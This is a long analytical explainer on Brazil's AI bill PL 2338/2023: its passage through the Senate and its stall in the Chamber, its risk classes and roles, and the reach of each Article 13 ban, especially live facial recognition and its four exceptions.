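# Banned uses of AI in Brazil's bill PL 2338/2023 and the regulator's role

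## The bill, its risk classes and the planned regulator

PL 2338/2023 is a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It covers companies and public bodies in every sector and sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a short list of uses, allows a longer list subject to extra duties, and places few requirements on most others. The Federal Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. As of December 2026, it is still not law.

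### From a commission of jurists to a Senate vote

Several AI bills were already before Congress when PL 2338/2023 appeared, and one of them, PL 21/2020 by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had passed the Chamber of Deputies. In 2022 the Senate's president set up a commission of jurists to help draft a single text to replace them, under an act cited in a later Senate transcript. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338 in May 2023. The bill reflected the jurists' conclusions, according to RedeGN's opinion piece *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*.

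That August the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the AI bills together. Senado Federal minutes show that the members elected Senator Carlos Viana as chair on 17 August 2023, and that he named Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, the member who weighs the amendments and rewrites the text. Gomes presented two reports in June 2024, followed by revised versions in July, at the end of November and twice in the first week of December. The committee had held twelve public hearings by early July, and it held another in September.

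The bill changed considerably in that time. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the bill as Pacheco introduced it, listed among its principles the traceability of an AI system's decisions, so that a court or regulator could hold a particular person or company responsible. The December 2024 draft, which Gomes attached to his opinion explaining the latest changes, *Complementação de Voto*, omits that principle from its list. According to the opinion, a risk assessment that was once mandatory for companies had become optional, out of respect for "economic liberty". Gomes also removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list because he considered the entry too generic and thought it could have unwanted effects on important sectors.

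Online speech was the last issue in dispute. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee approved the bill after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the party blocs. Under the deal, Gomes dropped a provision that the government's leader in Congress, Randolfe Rodrigues, called somewhat confusing. The opposition leader, Marcos Rogério, told Brasil de Fato that the disputed passages had threatened freedom of expression and that the text was now better but still unfinished.

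The committee voted on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate on 10 December. The official procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), lists 45 further amendments filed for the plenary. Their author withdrew 14 of them, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Senate then adopted the committee's text, rewording only Article 44, which covers a public database of high-risk systems. Four senators recorded votes against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Seven rival AI bills, including Bismarck's, were archived.

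Gomes's draft of 3 December is therefore close to the Senate text but not identical. The lists of accepted amendments for 3 and 5 December differ only by Amendment 157. Marcos Rogério wrote that amendment to leave rules on the circulation of online content, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend it, to a separate law. The account of the articles below follows the 3 December draft, so its wording may differ slightly from the Senate text.

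### Banned, high risk, and everything else

The bill's definition of an AI system is broad. It takes in any machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. Four things fall outside the law altogether:

- private use by an individual for non-economic ends
- systems built and used solely for national defence
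- research and testing before a system reaches the market, though testing in real conditions stays inside
- services that only store or carry data

The bill sorts the remaining uses of AI into three classes. Article 13 prohibits those it classes as "excessive risk", including harmful manipulation, social scoring by the state, autonomous weapons and, with exceptions, live facial recognition in public places.

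The bill sets the most rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, including hiring and dismissal, access to essential services, the ranking of emergency calls, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and border control. Many of these count as high risk only under certain conditions. Self-driving vehicles count only where their use could create a relevant risk to people's physical safety, and software for selecting students only where it is a determining factor in the decision. Under a general exception, a system that serves as an intermediate tool without influencing the result is not high risk.

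A company with a high-risk system must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's effects on fundamental rights and of measures to reduce the harm. It must also test the system, keep records and act against discriminatory bias. People affected by the system gain the right to receive an explanation, contest the outcome and obtain human review.

The bill does not name the remaining class, but some duties still apply to it. Whatever a system's risk, people have a right to know that they are dealing with AI, as well as rights to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. Developers of general-purpose and generative models (the kind behind chatbots and image generators) have separate obligations, which are heavier if the model carries what the bill calls systemic risk.

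These classes depend more on how a system is used than on its technology. Face-analysis software, for example, could run on much the same code in three uses that the bill treats differently. Software that only confirms that the person holding a phone is its owner falls outside the biometric entry in Article 14. Software that reads emotions is high risk. If the police connect the software to street cameras to identify passers-by in real time, it falls under the ban in Article 13 unless an exception applies.

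### Developer, distributor, deployer

Because a system's risk class depends on its use, it matters who is responsible for that use. The bill uses "AI agents" as a collective term for three roles, any of which can be held by a person, a company or a public body.

A **developer** (*desenvolvedor*) creates or commissions an AI system to put it on the market or use it in its own service, under its own name or brand. This definition applies whether the system is paid or free. A **distributor** (*distribuidor*) makes the system available for someone else to use. A **deployer** (*aplicador*) uses the system in its own name or for its own benefit, including by configuring and maintaining it or supporting it with data.

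Suppose a software company builds a tool that flags suspicious lung scans, a reseller offers it to hospitals, and a hospital buys it. The software company is the developer, the reseller is the distributor, and the hospital is the deployer. The developer must keep records of how it built the tool and pass on the information the deployer needs. The distributor must check that the tool meets the law's governance requirements before it goes on the market. The deployer must document testing and human oversight in its own use of the tool.

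A deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose becomes a developer under the bill. If the hospital turned its scan reader into a tool for deciding which patients to insure, it would take on the developer's obligations for that tool. Three amendments would have exempted changes of purpose alone from this rule. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. That seems right for a law built around uses, since a buyer could otherwise move a harmless product into a dangerous setting and leave the original maker with the developer's duties.

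### The preliminary assessment

The company itself first decides which risk class its system belongs to. Article 12 provides for a preliminary assessment, a simplified self-assessment that an AI agent can make before it sells or uses a system, to determine the degree of risk and the obligations that follow. This assessment is optional under Article 12, which uses the verb *poderá* ("may").

The bill offers incentives instead. The assessment counts as good practice, which can weigh in the agent's favour if a regulator later sets a penalty. It can also bring priority treatment when the agent seeks a formal conformity evaluation. An agent can ask other companies in the supply chain for the information it needs, subject to trade secrets. This matters most to deployers, who often know little about how a purchased system works.

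Article 12 makes the preliminary assessment voluntary, but companies have slightly less freedom than that suggests. Developers of general-purpose and generative systems must make one under Article 29. A company that wants to argue that its product is not high risk must file its assessment with the petition. Public bodies must publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems, and a sectoral authority can ask an agent to carry one out or hand over an existing one. Several parts of the bill therefore work properly only if most companies carry out the assessment.

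After notifying a company and hearing its defence, the coordinating authority can work with the sectoral authorities to change the risk class the company assigned to its system, and it can order a full impact assessment if it gives reasons.

The preliminary assessment is therefore a weak safeguard against banned uses. A use that fits Article 13 is unlawful even if it was never assessed or the company's own assessment cleared it. But Article 12 does not require an ordinary company to check for banned uses before launch, and a company that suspects its use is banned has some reason not to put that in writing.

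### The SIA

The bill would set up the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, from its Portuguese name), a network of existing federal regulators, instead of a single new AI agency. The ANPD, the federal data protection agency, would coordinate the network as the "competent authority". Federal executive bodies that already regulate a particular field, such as Anvisa for medicines and medical devices, would apply the law in that field as "sectoral authorities". The definition in Article 4 rules out any hierarchical subordination between them, so the ANPD would coordinate the other regulators without being their superior. The SIA would also include a council for regulatory cooperation and a committee of experts and scientists. The federal government would settle the exact membership by a later act. Business confederations would have no seats. Gomes rejected an amendment to give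 them three, because the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies and not to represent sectors of society.

### In the Chamber since March 2025

The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for the bill in April 2025. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) gave it 33 full members plus one seat that rotates among the smaller party groups. Motta chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur and Luísa Canziani, from Paraná, as chair. Such committees normally last for the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions and can be extended, according to Congresso em Foco (2025).

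The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) set out public hearings, followed by a report by Ribeiro and a committee vote. The hearings ran from 20 May to 30 September 2025, according to a study by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). There were early signs that the Chamber would not approve the Senate text without scrutiny. In an interview with Congresso em Foco, one of those preparing the hearings worried that small and medium developers could not bear the compliance costs of such complex legislation.

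The bill stalled at Ribeiro's report. In June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing it, Correio do Povo reported in *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also made progress conditional on talks with the Senate beforehand. The condition makes sense because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can restore its own wording.

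Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general elections. Ribeiro remained rapporteur during the campaign. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals now attached to it.

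The status of PL 2338 has not visibly changed since the elections. Ribeiro appears not to have published a report on it, and there is no sign of a vote in the committee or the plenary. In early December 2026 Motta celebrated the passage of a separate bill, on competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The Senate text therefore remains the reference point for Article 13, and article numbers in the following sections refer to it unless the sentence names another version.

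## What the bill bans, and how far each ban reaches

Article 13 prohibits the development, implementation and use of AI systems in seven situations. Only the ban on live facial recognition in public places has a list of exceptions. The other six bans cover systems that induce harmful behaviour, exploit vulnerabilities, predict crime from a person's character or past, enable child sexual abuse material, score citizens for the state, or serve as autonomous weapons. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for deputies by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society organisations, reproduces Article 13 as it reached the Chamber. That text differs from Gomes's draft of 3 December only in grammar and punctuation.

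The bans on harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities, crime prediction and abuse material all contain the phrase *com o propósito de* ("with the purpose of"). They apply only if someone was aiming at what the ban describes, so a bad result alone is not enough. The bans on social scoring and weapons do not contain this phrase.

The bill does not make clear whose purpose counts. It could be the maker's purpose in building the system, or developers and deployers could each answer for their own purposes. The second reading makes more sense in a law that prohibits "use" separately from "development". Under the first, a deployer could use an innocent product for a banned purpose and cite the maker's good intentions as a defence.

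### Inducing harm and exploiting vulnerability

The Senate text bans systems whose purpose is to instigate or induce people to act in a way that damages their own or others' health, safety or other fundamental rights, whatever technique the system uses. The 2023 text, translated into English in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), covered only "subliminal techniques", but it applied whether the harmful behaviour was the aim or merely the result. The Senate text therefore also covers open persuasion, but it no longer covers accidental harm.

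The ban covers a chatbot that its operator sets up to talk people with eating disorders into fasting. It does not cover a navigation app that sends a driver onto a flooded road by mistake, although the app's purpose is to influence where people drive. Cases such as a betting app that uses AI to pick the moment when each customer is most likely to bet again are less clear, because the operator wants revenue and may be indifferent to the harm. The ban covers this app if it is enough to aim at behaviour that is in fact harmful, such as compulsive betting, but not if the purpose has to include the harm itself. The wording allows both readings, and much of the ban's practical value depends on which one prevails.

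Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, read the bans broadly. Their first example is a mobile app that helps young people make intoxicants at home from cleaning products. A ban fits if the app exists for this purpose, but is much harder to apply to a general chatbot that answers the same question when asked. They also consider it forbidden to distribute language models that imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and cite a 14-year-old in the United States who died after compulsive use of such a chatbot. A company that sells companion chatbots would reply that it never aimed to cause harm, which might be a good defence under the ban on harmful behaviour.

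The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is harder for such a company to avoid, because it applies where the exploitation has "the aim or effect" of inducing harmful behaviour. The purpose phrase still comes first, so someone must set out to exploit a vulnerability, but they need not intend the harmful behaviour that follows. The final text, from Brazil's National Congress (2024), defines vulnerability as an aggravated imbalance of information or power, due for example to a person's age or to cognitive, social, ethnic or economic conditions. The 2023 text protected only "specific groups" and gave age and disability as examples.

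Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to detect when teenagers are lonely and keep them talking through the night. If their health suffers, the ban covers the chatbot even if the company only wanted longer sessions. The ban doesn't cover a homework tutor that uses simpler words for younger children, since it adapts to their age without exploiting it.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, instead bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, provided that significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A deceptive design that seriously harms users without anyone intending it could therefore break the EU rule but not Brazil's ban on harmful behaviour. Open persuasion towards a lesser harm could break Brazil's ban but not the EU rule.

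### Predicting crime

The crime prediction ban covers systems that evaluate the personality, characteristics or past behaviour (criminal or not) of individuals or groups to assess their risk of committing a crime or lesser offence, or of reoffending. The purpose phrase matters little here because assessing that risk is the whole function of such a product, and its maker can hardly deny it.

The bill bans software that scores prisoners for parole from their records and a personality questionnaire. It does not ban software that forecasts next week's burglaries street by street from the dates and places of earlier ones, as long as the software does not rate the people who live there.

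The ban is not limited to the police. A bank that uses new customers' past behaviour to score how likely they are to commit fraud appears to meet both elements. Checking whether a particular payment was fraudulent does not meet them. The Senate probably did not mean to outlaw ordinary fraud screening of customers, but the wording does not exempt it.

The EU's Article 5 is narrower on this point. It prohibits such predictions only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, and it allows AI to support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime. The Brazilian ban does not include the word "solely", so adding evidence from the case file would not make the parole software lawful.

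Article 14 makes the ban's reach uncertain because its tenth entry classifies systems very close to those Article 13 prohibits as high risk, and therefore permits them. The entry covers systems that administrative authorities use during investigations to predict an offence or its recurrence from profiles of individuals.

The contradiction looks like a leftover from earlier drafting. The 2023 text did not ban crime prediction. In AGORA's translation, one entry in its high-risk list covers assessments of an individual's risk of offending, used in criminal investigation and public security, and another covers profiling by administrative authorities. Later drafts banned the individual risk assessments and removed their entry from the high-risk list, but kept the entry on administrative authorities almost word for word.

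The two provisions are hard to separate by who uses the system. Article 14 refers to administrative authorities, which could include tax or environmental inspectors, but Article 13 names no user and covers lesser offences as well as crimes. A tax office that rates people by how likely they are to evade tax again fits both. A court could give the ban priority, which would leave the high-risk entry covering only software that assesses the credibility of evidence. The tax office could fairly reply that Congress does not usually set conditions for something it has just prohibited.

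Coalizão Direitos na Rede evidently doubts that the ban would prevail. It asks deputies to move crime prediction based on personal profiles from Article 14 to Article 13, and cites ProPublica's research on COMPAS, a risk-scoring system in the United States. Deleting the forecasting half of Article 14's tenth entry would have the same effect with less rewriting.

A nearby entry in Article 14 is easier to reconcile with the ban. It lets police search large datasets for behavioural patterns and profiles, subject to the high-risk duties. The ban applies once officers use a profile to rate how likely someone is to offend.

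### Abuse material and the purpose test

The ban on abuse material covers systems whose purpose is to enable the production or spread of material showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of children and adolescents, or to make such material easier to create. The wording covers material that merely "represents" abuse, which seems to include synthetic images. The ban applies to an app that a company sells for turning photographs of schoolchildren into sexual images, but not to a general image generator whose weak filters regularly let users make such images, unless someone can show that its maker intended this.

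Earlier drafts would have covered the image generator. Gomes's April 2024 draft, reproduced in a letter to him from Coalizão Direitos na Rede and allied groups (2024), banned any system that makes such material possible. His 28 November report kept the ban as a separate item and applied it regardless of the agent's intention. Five days later, he moved the ban under the purpose phrase.

The December opinion presents the new wording as one of the draft's main improvements because it expressly classes these systems as prohibited, but gives no reason for adding a purpose test. It also records that Senator Alessandro Vieira's Amendment 133 was rejected because Article 13 already contained the ban. In November, Gomes had partly accepted the same amendment to widen the protection of children. He may have narrowed the ban by accident while rearranging the list.

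Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants the purpose phrase removed from all four bans. It argues that an agent's intention is subjective and hard to prove, and that the law should target the harmful impact instead. Its main example is abuse material, which a tool can lawfully generate under the current Article 13 if nobody built the tool for that purpose. The coalition adds that this wording gives companies less reason to put strong safeguards in their products.

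The objection is strong for abuse material, but deleting the phrase would create another problem. A determined user can produce such material with almost any capable image model, however good its filters are. The November wording made no allowance for reasonable precautions, so read literally, it would have outlawed general image generators in Brazil. A purpose test avoids that and lets a company know in advance whether its product is lawful. Purpose is also easier to establish than the coalition suggests, because a regulator could infer it from the advertising, the training data, or what the company did after the first complaints.

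That still leaves careless developers outside the ban. A better rule would cover both systems designed for abuse material and systems released without reasonable safeguards against it. The Senate text partly addresses this gap, since Article 13 separately requires developers to take measures to curb banned uses.

The coalition's redraft of the ban on harmful behaviour removes the purpose phrase but brings back the requirement that the system use subliminal techniques. The ban would then cover hidden manipulation that nobody meant to be harmful, but it would probably not cover the chatbot that openly talks people into fasting.

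None of these versions applies to private, non-economic use, which Article 1 excludes from the law. Gomes specified in November that this exclusion also covers general-purpose and generative systems. Someone who makes abuse images for private use does not break this law, although criminal law still applies. Because the bill deals with AI only under civil law, Gomes rejected an amendment by Senator Mecias de Jesus that would have made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance in the Penal Code.

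### Social scoring by the state

The ban on social scoring has barely changed since the 2023 text. It applies only if all of the following are true:

- a public body uses the system to evaluate, classify or rank people
- the basis is their social behaviour or attributes of their personality
- the method is a "universal" score
- the score affects access to goods, services or public policies
- this happens in an "illegitimate or disproportionate" way

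The ban on social scoring covers a city that gives every resident a civic score based on fines, social media posts and neighbours' complaints, then uses it to order the queues for housing and nursery places. It doesn't cover a welfare office that ranks applicants for one benefit by income and household size, because that ranking measures need and is used for a single programme. Article 14 would normally class the welfare system as high risk.

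The bill does not define "universal", which could mean a score that covers the whole population or one that many services share. On either reading, an agency could try to avoid the ban by keeping several narrower scores. The words "illegitimate or disproportionate" weaken the ban further because they imply that some universal scores are acceptable. An agency could argue that its score serves a lawful aim and has mild consequences. A court would have to weigh that argument case by case, so the ban is not really outright.

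The ban does not cover private scoring, so a group of landlords or delivery platforms could share a behaviour score and shut people out of homes or work without breaching it. It is unclear whether the ban covers companies that run public services under contract. Article 23 expressly extends the public sector's duties for high-risk systems to such companies, but Article 13 has no matching extension. In the EU, by contrast, Article 5 as adopted in 2024 applies to both public and private scorers. It prohibits scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, so the landlords' score could well be unlawful there.

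The high-risk list does not fully make up for this. The 2023 text listed credit scoring as high risk, but the Senate text does not. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants it back on the list because of the risk of unfair discrimination. A private score can still count as high risk if it decides access to an essential service or to work.

### Autonomous weapons

Article 4 defines autonomous weapons systems as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 13 prohibits AI in such systems without any exception or purpose test, making it one of the broadest bans in the bill as worded. But most autonomous weapons are military, so the bill excludes them as systems "solely and exclusively" for national defence.

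The bill exempts systems used only for national defence, so its ban on autonomous weapons applies mainly to policing and private security. The ban covers a police drone that identifies an armed suspect and fires without an officer's decision. A drone from which an officer chooses and fires every shot doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. An army missile that picks its own targets is exempt if it serves only national defence.

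The words "solely and exclusively" rule out mixed uses, so a manufacturer that sells one model to both the army and the police cannot rely on the exclusion. The armed forces probably cannot either if they use such a weapon in a domestic law-and-order operation, although a government might call that defence too. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers exports, because the bill does not specify whether arming another country counts as "national" defence.

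The 2023 text did not mention weapons. Gomes's April 2024 draft, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede reproduced it, prohibited only autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or violated international humanitarian law. Human control required that the person in charge be able to limit where and for how long the weapon operated, approve decisions about the operational context, ensure that it identified targets reliably, prevent it from changing its mission without human validation, and interrupt it at any time. The draft also required a technical and legal review before development or purchase.

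The coalition and its allies asked Gomes to delete these conditions and ban the weapons outright. They argued that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and that any detailed rules belonged in a separate law after a wider public debate. They also pointed out that authorising such weapons was inconsistent with the bill's exclusion of national defence. In their letter, they warned that the draft could allow the weapons to be used within Brazil for public security.

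By November 2024 the bill included the unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that campaigners wanted. The ban changed little for the armed forces, whose weapons were outside the bill both before and after. It did change the rules for police, because the April draft would have let them use autonomous weapons under human control and the Senate text does not.

### Development and the research exemption

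The 2023 text and the April 2024 draft prohibited only the "implementation and use" of excessive-risk systems. Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked for "development" and "distribution" to be banned too, since it saw no justification for letting companies build and circulate systems that nobody could lawfully use. The Senate text added development but not distribution. A reseller that only offers a banned system to others could therefore argue that Article 13 does not name its activity. The bill does not define "implementation", so it is uncertain whether the word covers that activity.

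The ban on development also conflicts with Article 1, which exempts work done before release. A company could build parole-scoring software and try it on old court records without falling under the bill, although data protection law would still apply. Trying the software on prisoners with pending hearings would count as testing in real conditions, which the bill covers. By the same logic, a manufacturer could develop an autonomous police weapon almost to the point of sale.

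Gomes's November report supports both sides of this conflict. He rejected Amendment 137, by Senator Izalci Lucas, which would have exempted the design and development stages from the rules. His reason was that applying the law to every phase of AI was part of a "delicate and necessary" balance. But in the same report he widened the exemption for testing and development, to reinforce that the law mainly regulates use.

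The plain wording favours the exemption, because Article 1 excludes the activity from the law, so Article 13 never applies to it. On this reading, the ban on development would matter mostly after release, for instance when a company retrains or adapts a banned system already on the market. A court could instead treat Article 13 as a special rule that overrides the exemption, since the word "development" would otherwise have little effect.

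There is good reason to exempt research, since researchers may need to build a manipulative chatbot to learn how to detect one. The purpose phrase would probably protect them even without the exemption in Article 1, because their aim is to study the harm. The ban on autonomous weapons has no such phrase, so outside national defence, researchers who build one to study its failures would depend entirely on the exemption.

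## Live facial recognition and its four exceptions

Item IV of Article 13 prohibits AI in systems for remote biometric identification, in real time and in places open to the public ("identificação biométrica à distância, em tempo real e em espaços acessíveis ao público"). A system must meet all these conditions to fall under the ban. A camera in a square that compares passing faces with a list of wanted people meets them, but a phone that unlocks for its owner does not, because Article 4 treats checking one person against a stored template as authentication.

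The ban has four exceptions, and the judge's part is different in each.

| Exception | When it applies | The judge's part |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Investigations and trials | There are reasonable signs that someone took part in an offence, no other available means can prove it, and the offence is not a minor one | Must authorise the use beforehand and give reasons |
| (b) Victims, missing people and threats | A search for crime victims or missing people, or a grave and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety | None stated |
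| (c) Crimes in progress | Someone is caught in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison | Must be told immediately |
| (d) Fugitives and court orders | Recapturing escaped defendants, or carrying out arrest warrants and restrictive measures | Has already ordered the arrest or measure, but does not approve the scanning |

Only exception (a) requires a judge to approve use of the system in advance. Suppose the police have evidence against a robbery suspect and want to search street cameras for the suspect's face. Under (a), they need a judge's permission and must show that nothing else would work. If they first obtain an arrest warrant, they can run the same search under (d) with no further permission. This makes some sense, since a judge has by then examined the case against the suspect, but that judge has not considered whether to scan everyone else.

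Exception (c) is also broader than it looks, because Brazilian criminal procedure counts people as caught in the act (*flagrante delito*) if the police chase them straight after the crime or find them soon afterwards with a weapon or stolen goods.

Paragraph 2 of Article 13 requires that use under any of the four exceptions be proportional and strictly necessary to the public interest, and that it respect due process and judicial control. It also refers to the guarantee against discrimination and to the data protection law "where applicable", and requires the responsible public official to review the algorithm's inference. "Judicial control" probably does not mean a judge's approval in every case, because that would make the express requirement in (a) redundant. In practice, the police would decide what is strictly necessary, and a court might examine that decision later.

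### The stricter rule of 2023

The 2023 text covered the same technology in a separate Article 15. In AGORA's translation, it allowed continuous remote identification for public security only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge had authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. Both conditions applied to all three permitted cases: crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. Police use would have been unlawful until Congress passed that law, so the article amounted to a moratorium.

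The Senate text drops the need for a separate law, limits prior authorisation to exception (a), and adds the exception for fugitives and warrants. A smaller change, to the timing of the official's review, could matter as much to someone whom a camera misidentifies. The 2023 text required an official to review the match "before taking any action against the identified person". Paragraph 2 requires a review but sets no time for it, so an officer could detain someone first and check the match at the police station.

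The older rule required a judge to tie each search to a prosecution, which was unworkable for missing children, whose cases may not involve one. The Senate had a good reason to loosen this condition, but that reason does not apply to the warrant requirement.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is closer to the 2023 text. It requires a national law and, except in urgent cases, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. It limits live searches for suspects to a list of serious offences.

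### A wanted face on a city camera

Exception (d) covers the use of live facial recognition to carry out arrest warrants. For example, a city might connect its street cameras to a database of people with outstanding warrants, and a patrol might stop a man whom a camera flags as a match. The system has worked as intended if he is the person named in the warrant.

To find him, the software had to measure the face of everyone who walked past. Almost none of them were under suspicion, and no judge had approved scanning them. Any large city always has outstanding warrants, so exception (d) can justify leaving the system on permanently. The main obstacle to permanent use is the "strictly necessary" test in paragraph 2. A court could read that test as requiring a particular search for a particular person, but the Senate text omits the 2023 text's reference to individual prosecutions.

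The other difficulty is false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the cameras scan a million faces a day, 100 of which belong to wanted people, and the software recognises 90 of them. The number of innocent people it flags depends on how often it wrongly matches a face.

| Wrong matches | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 faces | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
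| 1 in 10,000 faces | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 faces | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

A vendor could truthfully describe the first system as 99.9% accurate on innocent faces, but eleven out of twelve alerts would flag the wrong person because innocent passers-by outnumber wanted people by about 10,000 to one. Operators can make the software stricter to reduce false alerts, but it will then miss more wanted people.

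The review in paragraph 2 should catch many of the false alerts, since an officer can compare the two photographs, but how many it catches depends on how sceptical the officer is. Gomes himself warned in November 2024 that human operators may trust an AI system's results too much and fail to question them properly.

### Recorded footage, shops and stadiums

The bill does not define "real time". If the term has its ordinary meaning, the ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. Police could film a demonstration in the afternoon and run every face through a database that night without needing any of the four exceptions. The delay makes little difference to a protester worried about ending up on a list. The bill also sets no minimum delay, so police could try to avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes before running the search.

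The bill's treatment of private use is also unclear. At a Senate hearing, in *Categorização e avaliação de riscos em sistemas de IA*, the digital-law specialist Patricia Peck pointed out that the exceptions cover only public security and judicial proceedings. She asked how the bill would apply to shopping centres, bank branches, schools, stadiums and drones that guard farms or factories. She preferred either less detail or an express mention of AI video surveillance for security protocols, contractual and legal duties, and the protection of vulnerable people.

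Read literally, the ban applies to all of them, because item IV does not specify who the user is. A supermarket would break the law by scanning shoppers for known shoplifters, though police at the entrance could scan the same people for outstanding warrants. The supermarket might be able to use exception (b) to look for a lost child, since the exceptions do not specify a user either. But paragraph 2 requires a public official to review the result, which suggests the drafters had the state in mind. Senator Mara Gabrilli proposed a further exception for monitoring patients. Gomes accepted other parts of her amendment, but that exception is not in Article 13.

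Stadiums are harder still because clubs have their own legal duties. ANPD's *Nota Técnica 4*, which is mainly about facial recognition in Paraná's state schools, refers to clubs that process fans' biometric data to comply with the General Sports Law of 2023. Checking each fan at the gate against the photograph linked to their ticket is probably authentication and therefore lawful. Using cameras to search the stands for people on a list is identification, and a club doing this for itself would have no obvious exception to rely on.

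### The campaign for a full ban

Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), a national campaign whose members include Coalizão Direitos na Rede, wants a total ban on facial recognition in public security. In Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*, the campaign's coordinator, the lawyer Horrara Moreira, said that wrongful arrests were the first problem to consider.

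In December 2025 the campaign and the coalition published a joint statement, Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). They argue that the exceptions cover every current use of facial recognition in Brazilian policing and prosecution, and that no governance structure in the bill applies to those uses. They consider mass scanning unconstitutional because it treats every citizen as a potential offender. They cite the rule as item VII, its number in an earlier draft. They ask the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, for limits and control mechanisms, but don't explicitly ask for a full ban, the campaign's usual demand.

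The campaign is largely right about current uses. Finding people with outstanding warrants is a central purpose of the existing systems, and exception (d) permits it without new approval. But the word "every" is a slight overstatement, because routine identity checks, or live tracking of a suspect before a judge has ruled, would fall outside the exceptions.

The claim about governance is overstated. Paragraph 1 of Article 23 requires an algorithmic impact assessment before biometric systems are used for identification. It also requires compliance with the law's principles and governance measures, safeguards for the people affected, and protection against discrimination. Under paragraph 2, the public body must stop using a system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks the assessment finds. The duty is not limited to real-time use, so it appears to cover searches of recorded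 footage too.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede makes the argument more carefully, calling the exceptions a "limbo normativo", or regulatory limbo, because the bill does not assign the permitted uses a risk class. The 2023 text listed biometric identification as high risk, but the only biometric entry in the Senate text's list concerns emotion recognition. Someone wrongly flagged by a camera may therefore lack the rights to an explanation and human review that apply to high-risk systems.

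The gap also weakens Article 23, because a police force could argue that paragraph 1, like the article's opening words, covers only high-risk systems in the public sector. Paragraph 1 is better read as covering all biometric identification, since it refers to biometric identification in general and would otherwise have almost nothing to regulate. Congress could settle the question by putting biometric identification back on the high-risk list.

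Gomes did resist one attempt to weaken these duties. Mecias de Jesus's Amendment 132 dealt with AI and the Penal Code, but it would also have lifted the public sector's governance measures wherever they endangered public security or hampered investigative tools. Gomes rejected both parts on the same civil-law ground. That reason is odd in a bill with detailed rules on when investigators may scan faces, but the rejection kept the impact assessment requirement for the police.

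The coalition's own redraft of item IV deletes all four exceptions and adds the words "for public security purposes". Police could then no longer scan crowds, even for a kidnapped child. But a shop would be free to scan its customers to find people who owe it money, because debt collection is not public security. The redraft would not classify private identification as high risk either, so it is less strict on private companies than the Senate text. The coalition may see the police as the greater danger, since a false match in a shop rarely leads to jail.

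The redraft would also ban emotion recognition in public or semi-open places, which the Senate text permits as high risk. Therapy would be exempt if it has informed consent and direct human supervision, but any use in predictive policing or automated assessment of behaviour would be ruled out. The coalition argues that nobody can infer emotions from facial features alone, because expressions vary between people and cultures. It compares the practice to the work of Cesare Lombroso, a 19th-century criminologist who claimed to recognise criminals by their bodies. If the coalition is right about the science, the accuracy tests required of high-risk systems should expose the problem, but the companies would run many of those tests themselves.

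### Arrests, errors and crime rates

Public authorities mostly defend the technology with arrest figures. ConJur's *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024) collected several from state governments. Rio de Janeiro reported more than 130 people detained since it began using the system at the previous New Year. Roraima tried it at June festivals and an agricultural fair in 2023 and reported 15 detentions. Another state department said the system had led to the detention of 52 wanted people and had identified 56 people who had breached court measures, five who were banned from stadiums and 12 who had used false documents.

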